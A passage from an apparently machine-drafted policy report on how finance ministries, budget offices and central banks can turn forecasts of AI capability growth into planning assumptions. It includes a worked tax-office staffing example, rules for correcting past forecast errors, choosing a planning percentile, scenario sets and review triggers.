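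Use of AI is nevertheless growing faster than the economists Karger surveyed expected. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with about 10% of American work hours at the start of 2030. The figure was 5.7% at the end of 2025, up from about 4% a year earlier. If it keeps rising by 1.7 points a year, it will pass their forecast in 2028. But AI may save only a few minutes of each hour it assists with, so faster adoption doesn't guarantee more output.

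A boom in AI companies' sales can also be too small to appear in national statistics. Even if all their customers were American, the $100 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 would be only about a third of 1% of American GDP.

The results in mathematics since May weaken one part of the sceptics' evidence. AI has clearly increased the rate of discovery in at least one science, as the most optimistic forecasts require. But mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, whereas a new drug must go through years of trials. So far, the large effects have come where answers are easy to check and few outsiders need to give permission, as in mathematics and inside the AI companies themselves.

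The case for adoption is stronger over the next two years, but the absence of a jump in GDP doesn't refute the case for capability, because most of its supporters expect the jump later. Hospitals and schools will provide better evidence than software firms. If AI use there starts to rise as fast as it has in technology and finance, regulation and habit are weaker barriers than economists have assumed. Karger's survey also included short-term questions. The team can already score the unemployment and inflation forecasts for March 2026, and early in 2027 it should be able to score the growth and productivity forecasts that run to the end of 2026.

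## Turning capability forecasts into planning assumptions

Governments have to write budgets before anyone can check whether these forecasts were right. The Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the American economy for Congress, expected in its February 2026 outlook that productivity would grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI (CBO, 2026). Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, give the size of that boost as 0.1 percentage points a year for a decade.

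A planning assumption is a stated value or range that an institution agrees to plan by until a set review date. The people who use it need a common figure because a hiring plan and a tax forecast based on different assumptions can't be combined into a consistent budget, but few of them need to believe the figure is exactly right.

### A procedure

A finance ministry or central bank could set an assumption about AI in seven steps:

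1. Write down the decision and choose the capability that matters most for it.
2. Collect forecasts of that capability from several groups, such as an expert panel, company staff and superforecasters, and keep their ranges as well as their medians.
3. Compare the forecasts with the recent trend on similar tasks.
4. Adjust for the errors that each source has made before.
5. Add the time that adoption will take.
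6. Choose which point of the range to plan for.
7. Fix a review date, and decide which observations would bring it forward.

Planners can easily base an assumption on the wrong capability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every 4 months in everyday computer use, every 7 in software engineering and every 20 in driving. Over 18 months, task length would not quite double at the driving rate but would grow 23-fold at the computer-use rate. A transport ministry that applied the software trend to driving would expect lorry drivers to face competition from AI far sooner than the driving trend suggests.

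### A worked example: tax caseworkers in 2029

Suppose that in December 2026 a tax office is deciding how many caseworkers to train to start answering letters and checking claims in June 2029. The office expects a new model to need a year of procurement, security checks and trials before staff can use it, so it has to forecast what models will be able to do in June 2028, 18 months after the decision.

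METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every seven, four or three months, depending on the period measured. At those rates, it would grow about 6-fold, 23-fold or 64-fold in 18 months.

An error in the growth rate matters more than a modest error in the starting point. If the office's estimate of today's task length is half the true figure, its forecast will also be half the true figure. If it assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one is three, its forecast will be too low by a factor of 11 after 18 months and 116 after three years.

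But a large error in the starting point can matter just as much. METR's 80% time horizon was about three hours in May 2026, while Naam's figures for real internal work were 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Tax cases involve old records and unwritten office habits, so they probably resemble internal work more than METR's tidy tasks. The example therefore starts from 10 minutes.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months | Where the figure comes from |
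|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold | 64-fold | Arithmetic |
| Longest case AI completes 80% of the time, June 2028 | 1 hour | 3.8 hours | 10.7 hours | Judgement: AI starts at 10 minutes and improves at casework as fast as at software |
| Share of staff hours spent on cases up to that length | 30% | 70% | 90% | The office's own records (invented here) |
| Share left after removing cases that need a person | 15% | 35% | 45% | Judgement: half of them do, for legal or other reasons |
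| Staff time saved, June 2029 | 8% | 19% | 25% | Judgement: checking AI's work and redoing its failures uses up 45% of the time |

(The 45% assumes that checking a case takes a quarter of the time it used to take to do it, and that staff redo the fifth of cases AI gets wrong.)

An 11-fold range in capability produces only a threefold range in staff time saved, because half of the work needs a person and AI can save at most the other half. The lower rows therefore deserve at least as much attention as the doubling time. If only a quarter of cases needed a person, the savings would be 12%, 29% and 37%. The example also assumes that the number of cases stays the same, although taxpayers with AI assistants may well write more letters.

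The adoption delay also has a large effect. If the office could adopt a model in six months, it would be using the models of December 2028, after 11-fold, 64-fold or 256-fold growth. If it needed two years, it would be using the models of June 2027, after only 1.8-fold to 4-fold growth. Those models are nearly finished, so the office would hardly need a forecast.

A central bank could build the same table for a whole occupation by replacing the office's records with survey data on how long workers' tasks take. It would also have to estimate how adoption varies between firms.

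### Correcting for past errors

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low, but there is too little evidence for a planner to raise each new one by the average past error. This is because the twelve clear results from the tournaments and panels aren't independent.

A standard formula gives the number of independent results that would carry as much information as n results with correlated errors: n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the average correlation between the errors. Nobody has measured r for AI forecasts, but if it is 0.5, twelve results carry about as much information as two independent ones.

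With so little evidence, a planner should apply only part of the correction. One rule is to apply the fraction n / (n + k), where n is the number of independent results and k is the number that would persuade the planner to apply half of it. If n and k are both two, the planner applies half.

Suppose past forecasts of benchmark scores were too low by an average of 1 in log-odds, and experts now predict a score of 60%. Applying the full correction would raise the forecast to 80%, and applying half would raise it to 71%. Correcting in log-odds keeps the forecast below 100%, while adding percentage points could push it above.

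The bias may also be changing at different rates for different groups of forecasters. In April 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that language models drafted under its researchers' direction. It reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year of Steinhardt's contest, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. Applying the same upward correction to both groups would make the researchers' forecasts too high. RAND's team also found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's forecasts of artificial general intelligence, so equal weights are a sensible default until there is one.

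A planner can easily count the same evidence twice. The four-month and three-month cases already reflect the recent acceleration, so the tax office shouldn't raise them further to correct for experts having been too cautious in the past. If progress slows, a correction based on the years of acceleration will introduce error.

The correction also applies only to the rows about capability. Forecasters underestimated test scores, but the experts in METR's 2025 trial greatly overestimated how much time AI would save programmers. The surprise among mathematicians is not a good reason for the tax office to raise its estimate of time saved.

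### Which point of the range to plan for

The tax office still has to choose a single number of trainees. Suppose it loses c for each percentage point by which it underestimates the saving from AI, and d for each point by which it overestimates it. Raising the planned saving by one point then avoids a loss of c if AI does more than planned, and adds a loss of d if it does less.

Let p be the chance that the outcome falls below the plan, c the loss from each unit of under-preparing, and d the loss from each unit of over-preparing. Raising the planned figure is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × c is greater than p × d. The two are equal when p = c / (c + d), so the best plan is at that quantile of the forecast range. If c is four times d, the institution should plan for the 80th percentile. The pinball loss that LEAP uses to score quantile forecasts is based on the same arithmetic.

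Suppose the office judges the seven-month case to have a probability of 40%, the four-month case 45% and the three-month case 15%. For staffing, overestimating AI is probably the more expensive mistake, because a shortage of caseworkers leaves tax uncollected, while surplus staff can move to other work. If a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, the office should plan for the 20th percentile of possible savings. This falls in the seven-month case, where the saving is 8%.

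If each percentage point of surplus staff costs one unit, the expected cost is 7.5 units when planning for 8% and 18.5 units when planning for 19%.

The same office also has to defend itself against false claims written by AI. Being unprepared for these could easily cost four times as much as over-preparing, so the office should plan for the 80th percentile, which lies in the four-month case. Two teams in the same office can therefore be right to plan for different speeds of progress, provided they start from the same probabilities. A ministry that imposed a single AI scenario on both teams would make one of their plans worse.

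The quantile rule fails in several situations:

- The cost doesn't rise in proportion to the error. A small shortfall in fraud defences may be harmless and a large one ruinous, so planners should compare the expected costs of whole plans instead.
- The range is too narrow, as it was in LEAP's longer FrontierMath forecasts. Planners have to widen or shift such a range before reading a percentile from it.
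- The institution can change the plan cheaply later. It may then do better to start small and keep its options open than to commit to any quantile.
- The plan changes the outcome. RAND's researchers give the example of Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that became a target for the industry. A large government order for AI services could likewise speed up the progress it was meant to prepare for.

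Officials may also underestimate the harm from preparing too much, which RAND's researchers describe as spread out and slow to appear, while the harm from failing to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone. For example, a rule that favours large companies over start-ups may prevent research that nobody will ever know about. If officials think under-preparing does four times as much harm as over-preparing, but over-preparing does twice as much harm as they think, the true ratio is two to one, and the right percentile to plan for falls from the 80th to the 67th.

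### What budget offices and central banks assumed in 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that the CBO's boost of 0.1 percentage points a year would make American output about 1% higher in 2036. That is close to Acemoglu's estimate, the lowest of the prominent forecasts. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a slightly larger effect, with GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and the yearly boost peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

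Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO and one of Dynan's co-authors, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume a bigger boost, though he doesn't think anybody can know the real number. According to AEI, an American think tank, the Trump administration forecasts that the economy as a whole will grow 3.0% a year, compared with the CBO's forecast of 1.8%. Over ten years that difference would make the economy about 12% larger, twelve times the effect the CBO expects from AI.

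A low assumption about growth from AI can be prudent even if it isn't the best forecast. A government that budgets for growth that doesn't come has to borrow or cut spending, while one that gets unexpected growth has extra revenue. An independent office should still publish the middle of its range and let the finance ministry choose a more cautious figure for revenue. If the office builds caution into its forecast, the ministry may add more without realizing the forecast is already cautious.

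Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points of yearly productivity growth in the business sector would leave GDP about 5% higher after ten years. After thirty years, federal debt would be 39 points below its projected level of 175% of GDP. But 30 of those 39 points come from assuming that spending on pensions, defence and other programmes wouldn't keep up with GDP. Politicians have usually let most of this spending keep up, so much of the saving may never appear.

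Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), expected in November 2025 that trend productivity growth would rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. AllMind's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* reports that the OBR also thinks AI could raise productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points over the next decade, but probably after its current forecasts end. In effect, the OBR assumes an adoption delay longer than its planning period.

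Over one or two years, other shocks can easily outweigh AI's effect on growth. LBC's *UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year amid Iran war* (2026) reports that the OBR cut its 2027 growth forecast from 1.6% to 1% in October. That 0.6-point cut is six times the yearly boost the CBO expects from AI.

*Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) explains that the OBR publishes its central forecast with alternative scenarios and fan charts, which show ranges of likely outcomes. The OBR also compares its old forecasts with what happened, most recently in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). A ministry could easily include its AI assumptions in such a report. After a few years, it could correct for its own past errors instead of relying on error records from forecasting tournaments.

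Central banks face disagreement over whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Lawder and Cowan contrast the CBO's small AI boost with the argument by the nominee for chair of the Federal Reserve that AI's productivity gains would justify lower rates. The CBO expects interest rates to rise in the long run by about as much as productivity growth. Both could be right at different times. Cheaper production can hold down inflation for a while, but a boom in data centres and the expectation of higher incomes raise demand for borrowing. A central bank therefore needs to make assumptions about when the gains will arrive as well as how large they will be.

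### Scenario sets

Using a single baseline keeps the numbers in a budget consistent, but it hides the uncertainty. Several governments and international bodies have therefore published sets of scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues describe four for the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. They consider all four plausible and give none a probability.

They illustrate each scenario with a rule for how the length of software tasks will grow. The table shows what the rules imply, counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

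| Scenario | Rule | Growth after 18 months | Growth by June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4.5-fold | About 27-fold |
| Progress continues | A doubling every 7 months | 6-fold | About 310-fold |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 7-fold | About 110,000-fold |

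The range for 2030 is very wide, and its upper end depends on the assumed reduction in doubling time, which the team itself calls relatively arbitrary. The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, but in 2034 if each took 3% less.

The range is too narrow for a plan that runs only to 2028. METR's measured trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, gives 18-fold growth over 18 months, well above the accelerating scenario. The bottom of the range, twice GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes, is also out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level, 4 hours 34 minutes, in November 2025, three months before the OECD published the paper. (The paper also gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes in one place, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) Progress could still stall in other kinds of work, but a planner should replace the software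 numbers.

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that these scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI's risks written for governments. If the scenarios and the report describe similar futures, a ministry shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios, also without probabilities. In two of them AI progress slows, in two it continues, and in one it accelerates sharply. The scenarios within each pair differ in factors such as adoption, job losses and security. In "Open Frontier", for instance, progress slows but AI still displaces many workers. This design suits economic planning better than the OECD's because it separates what AI can do from how people use it.

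The document is less careful about the pace of progress. It puts the time horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months, but elsewhere it gives a doubling time of about seven months. GPT-4, which also had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, came out in March 2023, and counting from then gives a doubling time of nearly five months. A department could reach very different conclusions depending on which passage it used.

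The office recommends testing each policy against all five scenarios. Staff ask what would help or hinder the policy in each one, who would gain or lose, and which actions would be useful in several. The tax office could discover that it should train caseworkers to do audits too, which would help if AI saves 8% of their time and help more if it saves 25%.

The UK's health department adapted the scenarios by assuming high AI capability throughout and varying access, security, adoption and international cooperation. It kept only the three scenarios with continued or accelerating progress. This is reasonable for studying how hospitals would cope with very capable AI, but it would be a poor way to decide how many nurses to train, because it leaves out the scenarios in which planning for too much AI does the most harm.

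A department can't use scenarios without probabilities to decide how much to spend, because the quantile rule requires a probability for each one. Choosing a budget already involves guessing these probabilities, though organisations often avoid stating them because they would be little better than guesses. Writing the guess down allows others to challenge it.

### Observations that force a review

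Another approach is to wait for evidence and commit in advance to acting on it. RAND's researchers recommend explicit triggers for reassessing a plan, and suggest two: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

A trigger is useful only if the institution can tell when it has happened, and both of these would be hard to observe. METR's current tasks are too short to show that AI had reached a time horizon of several weeks, and only the companies know how much of their research AI has automated.

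Later in the same review, the researchers warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and saturated many tests, but no single result has changed policy much. People find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means once AI crosses it. An institution can avoid much of this difficulty if crossing the threshold commits it only to a review, with a named official in charge and a deadline, and leaves the response open.

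The evidence to watch for depends on the decision. RAND's team argues that security measures should respond as soon as a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, because waiting for widespread use would be too late. A government can help workers in response to job losses and falling wages, but it needs years to expand unemployment insurance or retraining, so it has to build the system before it knows how many people will need it.

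The tax office can cheaply create its own trigger for revising its staffing plan. Every three months, it could give the newest model 200 closed cases that take a person about half an hour, and have caseworkers mark the results. In June 2027, AI should succeed on 80% of cases that take a person about 18 minutes if the doubling time is seven months, 28 minutes if it is four, and 40 minutes if it is three. A success rate of 80% or more on half-hour cases then would suggest that the staffing plan, which assumes seven months, underestimates how fast AI is improving. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so the office might want to repeat the result before it changes its recruitment.

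It should also set a trigger for slow progress. If AI still can't manage 15-minute cases by the end of 2027, when the forecast is 33 minutes even in the seven-month scenario, the office may need more trainees than it planned. Without one, every early review would move the plan towards more AI.

Regular reviews could follow the budget calendar. Many finance ministries update their forecasts twice a year, and in six months the task length would grow 1.8-fold to 4-fold across the three cases. The Government Office for Science developed its previous scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. If task lengths were doubling every four months, they would have doubled at least four times in between.
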